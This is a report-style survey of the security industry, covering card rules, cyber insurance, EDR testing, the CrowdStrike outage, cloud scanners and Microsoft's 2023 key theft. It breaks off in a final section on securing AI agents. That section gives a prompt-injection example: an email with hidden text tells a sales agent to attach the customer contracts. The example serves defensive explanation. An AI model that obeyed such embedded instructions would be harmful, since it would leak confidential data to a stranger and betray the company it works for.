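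Those figures partly support Visa's argument. If compliance made no difference, up to three in ten breached companies should have been compliant, but Visa said it had seen none. However, investigators examine a breached company much more thoroughly than an assessor examines an ordinary client. The card networks had also written the rules, so they had a reason to blame the companies. And if compliance can lapse within two weeks, as Visa believed it had at Heartland, a bank or customer can learn very little from an annual certificate about a company's current security.

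There is better evidence that the rules reduced the amount of data available to steal. Many merchants used to keep the full contents of a card's magnetic stripe, which is enough to make a counterfeit card. By March 2013 all the largest merchants had told Visa that they no longer did. Thieves could still intercept data in transit, as they did at Heartland and Target, but they could no longer expect to find years of it in one database. Richey also said that Visa's fraud rate had fallen by more than two-thirds over two decades, to less than six cents per $100. But about half of that period came before the standard, and banks had also become better at blocking suspicious payments.

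A change in liability probably did more to stop counterfeiting. From October 2015, when someone used a counterfeit card in an American shop, either the bank or the merchant bore the loss, depending on which had not adopted chip cards. A chip produces a new code for each payment, so thieves cannot use data copied from an old payment to make a working counterfeit. Visa reported that counterfeit fraud at merchants with chip readers was 76 per cent lower in December 2018 than in September 2015. Thieves could still use stolen card numbers online, where nobody checks the chip.

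### How insurers price a policy

Insurers began selling cover for internet risks in the late 1990s, and breach notice laws gave companies a clearer reason to buy it. A typical cyber policy pays for investigators, lawyers, notices to customers and lost business, and often for ransoms.

Suppose an insurer expects one in 50 clients of a certain size to make a $1 million claim each year. The expected cost is $20,000 per client, and adding 40 per cent for expenses and profit gives a base premium of $28,000. The insurer might then multiply this by 1.2 for a client that holds medical records and by 0.9 for one with good backups. A client with both would pay $30,240.

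Insurers have often set prices more crudely than this. In 2019 Sasha Romanosky and colleagues at the RAND Corporation published a study of the pricing formulas that insurers had filed with American state regulators. Many formulas used a flat rate or relied mainly on the client's industry and its revenue or assets. Only the more sophisticated ones adjusted the price for particular security measures.

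Insurers learned about those measures mainly by sending clients a questionnaire, and the answers could be wrong. In 2022 Travelers went to court to cancel a policy after a ransomware attack on its client, an electronics manufacturer. The client had said it used multifactor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity besides a password. Travelers said the client used it only for the firewall. The two sides agreed to cancel the policy.

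Clients could also misjudge what they had bought. After thieves stole card data from the restaurant chain P.F. Chang's, its cyber insurer did not have to pay the charges the card networks passed on through the chain's bank. The policy excluded liabilities the chain had taken on by contract, and it lacked the optional cover for card-network charges (Inside Privacy's *P.F. Chang’s Ruling Highlights Potential Pitfalls of Cyber Insurance*). In 2022, by contrast, a court ordered two insurers to cover Target's settlement with card-issuing banks under general liability policies, which were not written for cyber risks (Orrick's *Insurers obligated to indemnify retailer’s payment card claims following data breach*, 2022).

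### NotPetya and ransomware

On 27 June 2017, attackers released a program called NotPetya through an update to Ukrainian accounting software. It resembled ransomware, which locks a victim's files and demands payment for the key, but paying could not bring the files back. NotPetya spread from offices in Ukraine through the networks of multinational companies, including the shipping firm Maersk, the drug maker Merck and the food company Mondelez. A former White House official put the total damage at $10 billion. The American and British governments blamed the Russian military.

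Such an attack can cost an insurer far more than it collects in premiums. An insurer with 1,000 clients like those in the example collects $28 million and expects about 20 claims a year. If the claims are independent, it will almost never face more than 35 in a year. If one attack hits 200 clients on the same day, the insurer owes $200 million. Cyber claims are more likely to arrive together than fire claims from different cities, because companies around the world run the same software.

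Merck claimed about $1.4 billion under property policies that covered "all risks" and did not exclude cyberattacks. Its insurers refused to pay because the policies excluded hostile or warlike acts by governments. New Jersey courts ruled for Merck in 2021 and again on appeal in 2023, finding that the exclusion did not cover an attack on a company's accounting software. The remaining insurers settled in early 2024. Mondelez, which had claimed $100 million from Zurich, settled in 2022.

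In response, many property insurers rewrote their policies to either exclude cyber losses or cover them explicitly. Lloyd's of London told its members to exclude the most severe state-backed attacks from separate cyber policies that started or renewed after March 2023. These include attacks that seriously impair a country's ability to function. Clients therefore lost some protection against the most damaging attacks.

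Ransomware made cyber insurance more expensive and harder to get for ordinary clients. Criminals found that they could earn more by stopping a business from working than by selling its customers' card numbers, and claims rose sharply around 2020. By the end of 2021, American clients were paying more than twice as much as a year earlier for the same cover, according to the insurance broker Marsh. Insurers also lowered the maximum they would pay for ransomware claims, and many turned away companies that lacked multifactor authentication, backups kept off the main network, or software to monitor their computers. Prices began to fall in 2023.

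### Whether insurance improved security

Insurers could in principle do the card assessors' job better, because they lose money when a client suffers a breach and so have a reason to find out which protections work. But a 2021 study by the Royal United Services Institute, a British defence and security think tank, concluded that insurers had so far done little to improve clients' security. They lacked good data, and competition discouraged them from asking much of clients.

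The stricter terms since then have probably had more effect. A company that could not get cover without multifactor authentication had a strong reason to adopt it, though this does not show how many breaches it prevented. In 2023, Marsh McLennan, Marsh's parent company, compared clients' questionnaires with their claims. Companies that had tightened the settings on their computers were about 5.6 times less likely to have had an incident, while those using multifactor authentication were only about 1.4 times less likely. These are correlations based on clients' own answers, and companies that tighten their settings probably take many other precautions too.

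Critics also suspected that insurance encouraged ransom payments. The same British institute found no compelling evidence in 2023 that insured victims were much more likely to pay. But Tom Meurs's analysis of attacks reported to the Dutch police, completed in 2025, found that insured victims paid larger ransoms. Insurance could increase the size of ransoms without making payment much more likely, because a criminal who finds a victim's policy learns how much the insurer might contribute.

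Insurers could learn more from past attacks if they received full accounts of them. For a 2023 study, Daniel Woods and colleagues interviewed people who respond to breaches and found that lawyers, whom insurers often bring in first, commonly told investigators not to write a report because customers might use it in court. The insurer then paid for an investigation but learned little about which protection had failed.

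Some insurers have tried to recover their money from the firms they hold responsible. Heartland's two insurers paid out $30 million and demanded it back from Trustwave, and in 2024 a Delaware judge left most of that dispute for trial. Four other insurers sued the software supplier Blackbaud after covering 97 schools, charities and similar clients for losses from a breach at the company. A lower court dismissed their claims, but Delaware's highest court revived them in February 2026, according to Insurance Journal's *Delaware High Court Rescues Cyber Insurers' Subrogation Claims* (2026). A school or charity that has lost a few thousand dollars would seldom sue its supplier, but an insurer that has covered many such losses has more reason to. Travelers alone had paid out more than $1.5 million.

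## Endpoint detection and response

The monitoring software that insurers began to demand during the ransomware wave is called endpoint detection and response, or EDR. It records what programs do on each laptop or server, whereas an antivirus scanner checks files for known signatures. EDR software also looks for suspicious sequences of actions and lets security staff investigate and cut off a machine. Monitoring behavior helps against intruders who write new software for each victim or mostly use programs that are already installed.

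### One intrusion, step by step

The vendor's sensor, a small program on each machine, records when one program starts another, which files each program writes, which settings it changes and which addresses it contacts. The sensor usually sends these records to the vendor's cloud service, where analysts can search them later.

*Decoding the MITRE Engenuity ATT&CK Enterprise Evaluation* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2024) describes an intrusion that MITRE staged in 2022 to test endpoint detection and response products. An employee opens a Word document from an email. Hidden commands in the document download and run a program. The program contacts a server the intruder controls, changes a Windows setting so that it will run again after a restart, lists the other programs running, and searches Outlook for passwords. The intruder then uses a stolen password to log in to a second machine.

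If the downloaded program is new, a signature scanner will probably miss it. Most of the actions would also look harmless on their own, since many programs contact servers and support staff often log in remotely. But Word rarely needs to download and run a program, so an EDR product can raise an alarm or block the program at that point.

The alarm gives an analyst a diagram of which program started which, leading back to the email. The analyst searches the other machines for the same file and server address, then isolates the infected laptop. The sensor now blocks all the laptop's network traffic except its own link to the analyst, so the analyst can still examine the laptop but the intruder cannot reach it. The analyst then removes the program, reverses the changed setting and resets the stolen passwords, which the intruder could otherwise still use.

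All this depends on someone responding to the alarm, which Target's staff failed to do in 2013. Many companies therefore pay a vendor's analysts to monitor their machines around the clock. The software also can't record activity on a machine that has no sensor, such as a contractor's own laptop.

### From Google's disclosure to a federal order

In January 2010 Google announced that intruders in China had stolen some of its intellectual property and had targeted at least 20 other large companies. Breach notice laws did not cover such thefts, and few companies admitted to them. George Kurtz and Dmitri Alperovitch, who worked at McAfee when its researchers analysed the attack, founded CrowdStrike with Gregg Marston in 2011. Mandiant, which investigated break-ins, was already selling one of the first endpoint detection products, a tool for searching many computers at once.

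In January 2013 *The New York Times* reported that Chinese intruders had spent four months in its network. Mandiant found 45 pieces of custom malicious software, only one of which the newspaper's Symantec antivirus had caught. The next month Mandiant published a report that traced thefts from 141 organisations to a unit of the Chinese army in Shanghai. The intruders had kept access to a victim's network for 356 days on average, and in one case for almost five years. China denied the charge, but American prosecutors indicted five officers of the same unit in 2014. The report was also effective advertising for Mandiant's business of finding intruders in networks.

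That July, Chuvakin (2013), an analyst at the research firm Gartner, named the category "Endpoint Threat Detection & Response" after talking to vendors, customers and other analysts. He meant "threat" to cover more than malicious software, and by 2015 Gartner had dropped the word from the name.

In November 2014, intruders erased thousands of computers at Sony Pictures and published its internal emails. The FBI blamed North Korea. Sony hired Kevin Mandia, the founder of Mandiant, to investigate, and he wrote that standard antivirus software could not have detected the attack. His assessment helped excuse Sony and helped firms that sold an alternative to antivirus.

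Sellers still cite these attacks, but there is little evidence that any of them led many companies to buy the tools. Gartner (2014) put detection and response at less than 10 per cent of companies' security budgets that year and forecast 60 per cent by 2020. Gartner had also warned that the press was overhyping "advanced persistent threats", the industry's term for patient, skilled intruders. Four years after the Sony attack, *Our 2018 Update for “Endpoint Detection and Response Architecture and Operations Practices”* (Chuvakin, 2018) reported that most buyers justified the expense by citing cheaper investigations, faster detection and a better view of their machines.

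CrowdStrike's revenue also suggests a later start. It grew from $53 million in the year to January 2017 to $250 million two years later and $874 million two years after that. Ransomware fits these dates better than the espionage cases do. A company could overlook stolen designs but not computers that had stopped working, and insurers' demands added to the pressure.

A US executive order of May 2021 required civilian federal agencies to adopt EDR. It followed the discovery that Russian intruders had entered government networks through an update to SolarWinds software. The agencies' demand plainly came from compliance, but the wider market was already growing fast. CrowdStrike's revenue rose by 82 per cent in the financial year before the order and by 66 per cent in the year that included it.

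Companies got better at noticing intruders. In the cases Mandiant investigated, the median time between break-in and discovery fell from 416 days in 2011 to 24 in 2020. Ransomware accounts for part of the fall, because the attackers announce themselves when they demand payment. In the 2020 cases without ransomware, the median was 45 days, still a large improvement. Mandiant's clients are not a random sample, and the figures don't show how much of the improvement came from the software and how much from larger security teams.

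### How MITRE tests the products

In 2018 MITRE began publishing tests of EDR products. For each round it picks a real group of attackers, studies the group's methods and repeats them on a network where the vendor has installed its product. According to Forrester, vendors volunteer, pay to take part, and know in advance which group MITRE will imitate.

MITRE divides the attack into small actions and matches each to an entry in ATT&CK, its catalogue of attackers' techniques. It then grades what the product reported about each action:

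- None: the product has no record of the action.
- Telemetry: it recorded the action but did not treat it as malicious.
- General: it raised an alarm without explaining the action.
- Tactic: the alarm also identified the intruder's purpose.
- Technique: the alarm identified both the purpose and the method.

MITRE also marks alarms that came late or appeared only after the vendor had changed its settings. Later rounds added separate tests of whether the product blocked the attack.

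MITRE does not name a winner in its evaluations. MITRE Engenuity's *Articulate Your Capabilities with ATT&CK Evaluations* explains that vendors detect threats in different ways and that the tests are not a competition. Trifiletti's *MITRE ATT&CK Evaluations* adds that customers should look for the product that suits their own network. This is reasonable, because a bank with 50 analysts may want a record of everything, while a small manufacturer may want three alarms a week. But MITRE gave buyers hundreds of results without a guide to which ones mattered, so the vendors' marketing departments provided their own.

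### What "100 per cent" meant

Within minutes of the results for the round based on the criminal groups Carbanak and FIN7, a vendor emailed Forrester claiming to have "dominated" it. CrowdStrike advertised 100 per cent detection across all 20 steps of the attack. Shen and colleagues reanalysed the data and found that those steps contained 174 smaller actions. CrowdStrike's product missed 22 of them and raised no alarm for 88 of the 152 it recorded. A vendor could count a step as detected after detecting only part of it, so the advertisement could be literally true even though the product raised no alarm for most of the actions.

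Shen and colleagues reanalysed four rounds of results, covering about 16,400 detections. They found that the average share of recorded actions that raised an alarm rose from about 70 to 85 per cent between the 2020 and 2022 rounds. In the 2022 round, 25 of 30 products recorded enough for an analyst to connect the whole attack on each machine the product supported. Some of the improvement may reflect better preparation, since vendors knew which attackers to expect.

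Blocking was less reliable than recording. Of 22 products, 21 stopped the Word document attack, and 19 had done so by the time the downloaded program ran. When the intruder logged in to the second machine with a stolen password, 21 products eventually stopped the attack, but only half did so when the intruder downloaded and ran a malicious program. Only 12 blocked a test in which MITRE just copied system information, as an administrator might. Without the earlier steps of an attack, the products had little reason to treat the copying as malicious.

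Results from one round also did little to predict results in the next. Every product in the 2020 round recorded the intruder packing up files for theft, but only one of 30 did in 2022, when MITRE used a different method that came under the same catalogue entry. A product that "covers" a technique can therefore miss an intruder who uses a different method of carrying it out.

Shen and colleagues could not measure false alarms because MITRE had not published data on them, a serious gap. MITRE began adding harmless activity to the tests in 2024. William Booth, who manages the evaluations, told CyberScoop that some vendors had detected 100 per cent of the attack with a false-positive rate of 90 per cent (*Latest round of MITRE ATT&CK evaluations put cybersecurity products through rigors of ransomware*).

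Forrester's *Don’t Trust Vendor Claims About Getting 100% On The MITRE ATT&CK Evaluations* (2024) pointed out that some of the techniques MITRE tests are everyday actions, such as opening a command window. A vendor that claimed 100 per cent had probably chosen its results selectively or used settings no customer could tolerate.

### The vendors leave

The number of participants fell sharply after 2023. The counts up to 2022 come from Shen and colleagues, and the later counts come from Techzine's *Why did so many security vendors abandon MITRE’s stresstest?* (2025).

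| Round | Attackers imitated | Vendors |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | APT3 | 12 |
| 2019 | APT29 | 21 |
| 2020 | Carbanak and FIN7 | 29 |
| 2022 | Wizard Spider and Sandworm | 30 |
| 2023 | Turla | 29 |
| 2024 | Two ransomware groups and North Korean hackers | 19 |
| 2025 | Scattered Spider and Mustang Panda | 11 |

Microsoft withdrew from MITRE's evaluations in June 2025, and SentinelOne and Palo Alto Networks followed on the same day in September. All three said they wanted to spend the time on their products. MITRE's technology chief, Charles Clancy, accepted that the test took a lot of work, and told Infosecurity Magazine that his team might have made that year's test too hard (*Major Cyber Threat Detection Vendors Pull Out of MITRE Evaluations Test*, 2025). MITRE had also let its yearly meeting with vendors lapse. An engineering director at CrowdStrike, which did take part, called the tests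 "vendor theater" that companies entered for publicity.

There may also have been a simpler reason. Palo Alto Networks said in its withdrawal statement that it had identified 100 per cent of techniques in the previous two rounds, so another round was unlikely to improve its advertising and could easily have weakened it.

The 11 remaining vendors averaged almost 100 per cent in 2025, according to Techzine, which thought the scores too high to be taken seriously. Sophos advertised 100 per cent detection, but Forrester's *MITRE ATT&CK Evaluations Return* reports that Sophos's product also generated hundreds of alerts, while CrowdStrike's generated a handful. Sophos's product was also one of three that blocked harmless activity in a test for false alarms, according to the same report.

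MITRE set up an advisory council in February 2026, and at least one smaller vendor, Field Effect (2026), has said it will take part in this year's evaluations. Poireault (2026), in *Major Cyber Threat Detection Vendors Turn to New UK Testing Program*, reports that some larger vendors (CrowdStrike, Palo Alto Networks, Sophos, Fortinet and Broadcom) have joined PIVOT, a rival test run by the British company SE Labs, with results due in January 2027.

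SE Labs gives scores, does not tell vendors when attacks will come, and forbids artificial settings. It also shows the evidence to analysts at Gartner and Forrester before publication. These rules address most of the complaints about MITRE's tests, but a vendor can still leave after a bad result.

### The CrowdStrike outage

EDR sensors on Windows usually include a driver that runs in the kernel, the core of the operating system. From there a sensor can record almost everything and is hard for an intruder to turn off, but a fault there crashes the whole computer. Sensors also need new detection rules several times a day, and vendors sent these out faster and with less testing than they did new versions of the software.

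On 19 July 2024 CrowdStrike sent its customers a faulty set of rules. *The 21st Field* (Tokar, 2026) traces the failure to a five-month-old mismatch in the software. One part described 21 inputs for a certain kind of rule, while the code that ran the rules supplied only 20. This caused no problems as long as every rule accepted any value for the last input. When a new rule required a particular value, the software tried to read a 21st item from a list of 20, accessed invalid memory, and crashed Windows. CrowdStrike's own checking tool had passed the rule because it was also written for 21 inputs.

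CrowdStrike withdrew the rules after 78 minutes, but machines that had crashed usually crashed again when they restarted. Somebody had to start most of them in a special mode and delete the file by hand, often after finding a recovery key for the encrypted disk. Microsoft estimated that the update had affected 8.5 million machines, less than 1 per cent of all Windows computers, but many of them were used by airlines, hospitals and banks. Delta Air Lines alone cancelled about 7,000 flights. Parametrix, which insures companies against computer outages, estimated direct losses of $5.4 billion among the 500 largest American companies, excluding Microsoft.

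Each of these companies had sensible reasons to choose a leading product, but because so many chose the same one, a single mistake stopped them all on the same morning, much as NotPetya had hit many insured companies at once. Some of the harm was an externality, since stranded passengers had no say in what software an airline used. CrowdStrike's standard contract limited what even its customers could recover. Delta sued, and in 2025 a Georgia judge allowed most of its case to proceed.

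CrowdStrike added the missing check on the number of inputs and now sends new rules to a small group of machines before the rest. Customers can also choose to receive the rules later. Microsoft began requiring security vendors in its partner programme to release updates gradually, and built a tool that lets Windows download a repair when it cannot start.

Microsoft is also giving vendors a way to run their products outside the kernel, and began a private trial in July 2025. This should make a crash in one of those products less likely to disable the computer. It also makes vendors more dependent on Microsoft, which sells a competing product. Microsoft had partly blamed the outage on its 2009 commitment to the European Commission to give other security firms the same access to Windows as its own products.

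Customers mostly stayed with CrowdStrike. *CrowdStrike Is ‘Cybersecurity's Infrastructure Layer’ For AI Era* (Alspach, 2026) reports that the company's results for the quarter ending in July 2026 beat Wall Street's expectations. Leaving would have meant replacing the sensor on every machine and retraining analysts, and a competitor's driver could have failed the same way.

### Who owns the products now

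Chuvakin's 2013 post listed six main examples of the new category. Only one of their sellers, CrowdStrike, has grown into a large independent company.

| Seller in 2013 | What happened |
|---|---|
| Mandiant | FireEye bought it at the end of 2013; Trellix now has the endpoint product, and Google bought the investigation business in 2022 |
| Carbon Black | Bit9 bought it in 2014, VMware in 2019 and Broadcom, as VMware's new owner, in 2023 |
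| Guidance Software | OpenText bought it in 2017 |
| RSA | Passed to Dell in 2016 and to private investors in 2020 |
| CounterTack | Merged with GoSecure and took its name |
| CrowdStrike | Sold shares to the public in 2019 and remains independent |

Larger firms entered the EDR market early. Cisco was already in Gartner's guide to these products in December 2015. Palo Alto Networks, the firewall maker, entered through acquisition.

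Some later competitors lost most of their value. BlackBerry paid $1.4 billion for Cylance in 2019 and agreed to sell it less than six years later for $160 million in cash, plus some shares. Cybereason, once valued at about $3 billion, reportedly lost around 90 per cent of that valuation in a 2023 funding round. In 2025 it agreed to a takeover by LevelBlue, a security services company that had also bought Trustwave, Heartland's former assessor.

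Microsoft launched its own EDR product in 2016 and includes it in its most expensive business licences, so a company with those licences has to justify paying CrowdStrike as well. According to the research firm IDC, Microsoft had about a quarter of the market for business endpoint security in 2023. IDC again named it a leader in October 2026 (Lefferts, 2026, *IDC MarketScape names Microsoft a Leader in the 2026 Worldwide Modern Endpoint*). Bundling has not eliminated the EDR specialists, as it nearly did the companies selling basic virus scanning for home computers. Microsoft still charges for EDR, and many companies want to monitor machines that do not run Windows or prefer a security supplier that did not write their operating system.

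## Cloud security

In 2006 Amazon began renting out storage and servers over the internet, and Microsoft, Google and others followed. A company's developers could now create a server or database in minutes without asking the staff who managed the firewall, and one wrong setting could expose it to the whole internet. The main cloud security products look for such settings.

### Who is responsible for what

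A company with its own data centre has to secure everything in it, from the door locks to the passwords. In the cloud, the provider and the customer divide this work, an arrangement known as shared responsibility. The provider secures the buildings, the machines and the software that keeps customers' data separate. The customer decides who can log in, what each program can do and which data outsiders can reach.

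How the provider and customer divide security work depends on the service. A company that rents a bare server has to update the operating system itself. One that rents an email service leaves the software to the provider and manages only its accounts and settings.

Amazon's cloud customers keep files in containers called buckets. A bucket's settings can allow access to a single program or to anyone on the internet, and many companies made theirs public by mistake. In 2017 Deep Root Analytics, a contractor for the Republican National Committee, left files on 198 million American voters in a public bucket, where anyone who found the address could download them. Since April 2023 Amazon has blocked public access to new buckets by default.

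### How a scanner finds a path to the data

Cloud providers offer an interface, or API, through which software can request a list of what an account contains and how the customer has set it up. A scanner uses this interface, so the customer doesn't have to install a sensor on every machine. A modern scanner works roughly as follows:

1. The customer gives the scanner permission to read the account's settings but not to change them.
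2. The scanner requests a list of every server, bucket, database, user and network rule, with its settings.
3. It compares each setting with a rule, such as "no bucket of customer records is open to the public", and reports any violations.
4. It copies the servers' disks and searches the copies for outdated software and stored passwords.
5. It joins the results into a map. A link from one item to another means that someone who controls the first can reach or use the second.
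6. It searches the map for chains of links that lead from the internet to sensitive data.

Suppose a retailer has 200 servers running web software with a known flaw. A scanner that only lists faults will produce 200 warnings. But only ten servers accept connections from the internet, and only two of those have a role (a set of permissions for a program) that lets them read customer records. The map ranks those two first. The retailer can break each chain by updating the software, closing the connection or narrowing the role.

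The permission behind a link can depend on several documents. In Amazon's cloud, the scanner has to combine the role's policy with the bucket's policy and any limits the customer has set for all its accounts. An explicit denial in any of them overrides permission in the others.

The map shows what the settings allow, not whether anyone is exploiting them. An intruder who has stolen a valid password may change no settings. A scanner that reads the account once a day can also miss a bucket that was public for an hour.

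### Dome9, Evident.io and RedLock

The first companies to sell such checks described them in terms that buyers already knew. In 2014, Dome9's website advertised "bulletproof firewall security for cloud servers", according to Workbench. Its product kept administrative ports closed and opened them on demand. Evident.io's website offered security and compliance automation in 2016, and RedLock's emphasised compliance and safe moves to the cloud in 2017. Workbench attributes this choice of terms to security chiefs not yet having a budget for cloud security, while many large companies were still deciding whether to move.

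The old vocabulary was also fairly accurate. Dome9 did manage firewall rules, and Evident.io's product checked a customer's settings against security and compliance requirements, according to Palo Alto Networks (2018), which bought the company. Companies had been doing much of this by hand, in audits that were out of date as soon as a developer changed something. Sellers could build their checks from existing compliance rules and sell to customers who already had to pass an audit.

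Two firewall companies bought all three start-ups in 2018.

| Company | Founded | Buyer | Date | Price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evident.io | 2013 | Palo Alto Networks | Announced 14 March 2018 | $300 million |
| RedLock | 2015 | Palo Alto Networks | Announced 3 October 2018 | About $173 million |
| Dome9 | 2010 or 2011 | Check Point | Completed 23 October 2018 | $161 million |

The founding dates come from Workbench, except Dome9's date of 2011, which comes from Check Point (2018). Press reports, including SiliconANGLE's *Check Point acquires Israeli cloud security startup Dome9 for $175M* (2018), put Dome9's price at $175 million. The lower figure comes from Check Point's annual report, which accounts separately for payments tied to later work by Dome9's staff.

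Palo Alto Networks combined Evident.io's compliance checks and RedLock's threat analysis in a single product, later named Prisma Cloud. Workbench thinks both start-ups already had much in common with Wiz, and that nobody can know whether they would have become very large companies on their own. By early 2019, Gartner was calling the category "cloud security posture management".

### The Capital One breach

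Capital One, a large American bank, was an enthusiastic early customer of Amazon's cloud. It wrote its own tool for checking cloud settings, Cloud Custodian, and released it for free in 2016.

In March 2019 Paige Thompson, a former Amazon engineer, found a badly configured firewall in front of one of Capital One's web applications. The firewall would forward requests to addresses that outsiders should not have been able to reach, including an internal one where a server in Amazon's cloud collects temporary passwords for its role. Thompson used the firewall to obtain these passwords, then used them to list and copy the bank's storage buckets. The firewall's role could read far more data than a firewall needs. Capital One had encrypted the data, but the stolen passwords also let Thompson decrypt it.

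Capital One learned of the breach in July, when a stranger emailed to say that its data appeared to be on GitHub, a code-sharing site. The bank blamed a "specific configuration vulnerability", according to *Capital One fined $80M by regulators over 2019 data breach*. The breach affected about 100 million people in the United States and 6 million in Canada, most of them credit card customers or applicants. It exposed about 140,000 Social Security numbers and 80,000 linked bank account numbers (National Law Review's *Capital One Settles with Bank Regulator for $80M for Data Breach*). A jury convicted Thompson in 2022.

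In August 2020 the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which regulates national banks, fined Capital One $80 million, or about 75 cents for each person affected. The OCC (2020) found that the bank had not set up effective ways to assess risks before moving important systems to the cloud, and had been slow to correct the problem. The regulator dated the move to around 2015, according to Willkie's *OCC fines Capital One $80 million for cloud security violations* (2020), so the weakness had lasted for years. The bank's internal auditors had missed many faults, and its directors had not held managers to account for those the auditors did report. Capital One neither admitted nor denied the findings. It later paid $190 million to settle customers' claims.

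Amazon's responsibility for the breach was harder to determine. Under the shared responsibility model, Capital One had to configure the firewall and the role. But Amazon's service gave out credentials in response to a simple request, which made a firewall mistake much more dangerous. In November 2019, Amazon introduced a version that was harder to exploit, but left it to customers to require its use.

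Capital One spent more than $100 million on clean-up and response, according to ORX News. We can't infer from that figure how much Capital One or anyone else increased spending on prevention. The Federal Reserve ordered the bank's directors to submit a plan for better risk management within 90 days, so Capital One itself must have spent some more on controls.

Spending in the wider market shows no obvious jump after the breach. In August 2018, almost a year before the breach became public, Gartner forecast that customers would spend $459 million on cloud security products in 2019. It later put the 2019 figure at $439 million. In mid-2020, it expected spending to grow by a third that year, more slowly than it had forecast for 2019. These figures cover more than settings scanners, and the pandemic complicates any comparison with 2020, so they could hide a modest effect. But the breach cannot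 have started the market, because the three early companies had all found buyers the year before.

### Wiz and Google

Four Israeli engineers founded Wiz in 2020. They had sold an earlier cloud security company, Adallom, to Microsoft in 2015 and then worked on cloud security there. Workbench reports that Wiz grew from $1 million to $100 million in annual recurring revenue in 18 months, and that a quarter of the 100 largest American companies were soon customers.

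Workbench attributes this partly to Wiz's technology, which needed no software on the customer's machines and joined its findings into a map, or graph. Evident.io and RedLock had already worked without installed software, as had Dome9, according to Check Point's announcement. Orca Security, a direct competitor, sold such a scanner before Wiz did, and sued Wiz for patent infringement in 2023. The map probably mattered more than the lack of installed software, because customers could use it to see which few of their thousands of warnings to deal with first.

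Timing also helped Wiz. Companies spent about $20 billion on cloud services in 2015, by Workbench's figures, while Amazon's cloud business alone recently took in $40 billion in a single quarter. Wiz did not have to persuade customers to move to the cloud. Many had moved in a hurry during the pandemic, which left them with more to scan and less knowledge of what they had. Wiz's competitors could draw on the same demand, but one of them, Lacework, was sold to the firewall maker Fortinet in 2024 for a small fraction of the $8.3 billion at which investors had valued it in 2021.

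The cloud providers had their own scanners, and Microsoft included basic settings checks at no extra charge. A customer that used two or three providers still had a reason to pay for one product that covered them all.

In March 2025 Google's parent company, Alphabet, announced that it would buy Wiz for $32 billion in cash. Wiz had earlier turned down an offer from Google that was $9 billion lower, according to Fortune's *Wiz founders’ bold bet* (2025). The purchase closed on 11 March 2026, after competition authorities had spent a year reviewing it (Cleary Gottlieb's *Google Completes $32 Billion Acquisition of Wiz* (2026)).

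Alphabet (2026) recorded the price of Wiz as $29.5 billion, after adjustments and excluding pay arrangements that apply after the purchase. That is still about 46 times the combined price of Dome9, Evident.io and RedLock. Alphabet assigned $3.6 billion of it to Wiz's patents and technology and $4.5 billion to its customer relationships. Most of the rest was goodwill, the part of a price that a buyer cannot assign to any specific asset.

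TechInformed's *Google closes its largest ever deal acquiring Wiz* reports that Google has promised to keep serving Wiz customers who use other clouds. Amazon's and Microsoft's customers can therefore still use Wiz, but they now give their cloud provider's competitor a detailed map of their systems.

### The key that opened Microsoft's mailboxes

A scanner can read a customer's settings through the provider's interface, but it cannot inspect the provider's own security in the same way. In May and June 2023, intruders linked to China exploited weaknesses on Microsoft's side to read email at 22 organisations and in 503 related personal accounts. The victims included the US commerce secretary and the US ambassador to China, and the intruders downloaded about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone. *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024), a report by the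 Cyber Safety Review Board, explains how they did it. The US government had set up the board, a panel of officials and outside experts, to study major incidents.

When someone logs in to Microsoft's email service, an identity system issues a token, a digital pass signed with a secret key. The email service checks the signature and opens the mailbox. The intruders had obtained one of these keys, so they could sign their own tokens without knowing anyone's password.

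Microsoft created the stolen key in 2016 and had meant to retire it in March 2021. But it was still replacing this type of key by hand, and it stopped doing so that year after the process caused a major outage. It had no automatic alert for keys that were too old. The key should have worked only for consumer accounts, but a flaw in Microsoft's software made the business email service accept it too. Together, the key and the flaw gave the intruders access to almost any mailbox on the service.

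A customer's own settings therefore made no difference to its exposure. The State Department discovered the intrusion because it paid for a premium licence that included a log of each time someone opened a mailbox item. Its analysts had used this log to build an alarm they called "Big Yellow Taxi". Few of the other victims, if any, had the same logs. The Commerce Department, which learned from Microsoft a week later that it was also a victim, could not reconstruct everything the intruders had done, because Microsoft had not collected those records for customers on cheaper licences. The board recommended that cloud providers include such logs at no extra charge, and noted that Microsoft had recently stopped charging for some of them.

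Even Microsoft could not find out how the intruders got the key. It investigated 46 theories and had confirmed none by the time the board finished its review. In September 2023, Microsoft told the public that the key had probably leaked in a crash dump, a copy of a failed program's memory. It soon realised it had no evidence of a dump containing the key, but did not correct the statement for six months. During that time, customers deciding how far to trust the service had only the mistaken explanation.

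The board concluded that the intrusion was preventable and that Microsoft's security culture was inadequate. Other large providers had protections that Microsoft lacked. Google, for example, keeps a database of many of the passes it issues, so it can reject one it never issued. The board learned about these differences by interviewing the providers. An ordinary customer has little chance of learning about them, though they matter a great deal when choosing a provider.

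Microsoft's president told Congress in June 2024 that the company accepted responsibility for every issue in the report. That makes it hard to argue that the report was biased, although the board's deputy chair, Dmitri Alperovitch, had co-founded CrowdStrike, a Microsoft competitor. Joyce (2024), a board member, writes in *Cyber Safety Review Board* that Microsoft had since made a significant effort to replace old technology and improve its basic security.

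Outside researchers sometimes find a provider's faults. Wiz examined what Microsoft had published about the stolen key and concluded that the key could open many more kinds of application than Microsoft had first said. Wiz also found a flaw that could have affected the console Amazon's customers use to manage their accounts, according to The National CIO Review's *Google Finalizes $32B Acquisition of Wiz to Strengthen Cloud and AI Security*. But researchers can examine only what they can reach from outside, and Wiz's researchers now work for Google, which competes with both Microsoft and Amazon.

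The board reported that providers do not always publish a flaw when customers don't need to do anything to fix it. This makes it hard to judge Gartner's much-quoted 2019 forecast that customers would be to blame for 99 per cent of cloud security failures through 2025. Customers' mistakes are probably far more common than providers' mistakes, but a count of known failures will miss some of the latter. It also gives one storage bucket left open to the public the same weight as a compromised key to almost every mailbox on a service.

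The board wanted the government's cybersecurity agency to check every year which protections the large providers used and publish the results, naming any company that refused to answer. In January 2025 the new administration dismissed the board's members, who were investigating Chinese break-ins at American telephone companies.

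## Security products for AI agents

AI agents mostly run on the laptops and cloud services that companies already protect, but older security products can miss what an agent does wrong because it has a valid account and uses approved software. If an agent emails a confidential contract to a stranger, an EDR sensor records an ordinary program sending an email. Security firms now sell products that check what agents can access, what they read and what they do.

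### Following one email

Suppose a company's sales agent reads incoming email, finds documents and replies to customers. A stranger writes to ask for a price list. In text too small for a person to notice, the email also tells the agent to attach the company's customer contracts. Five types of product could stop this prompt injection at different points:

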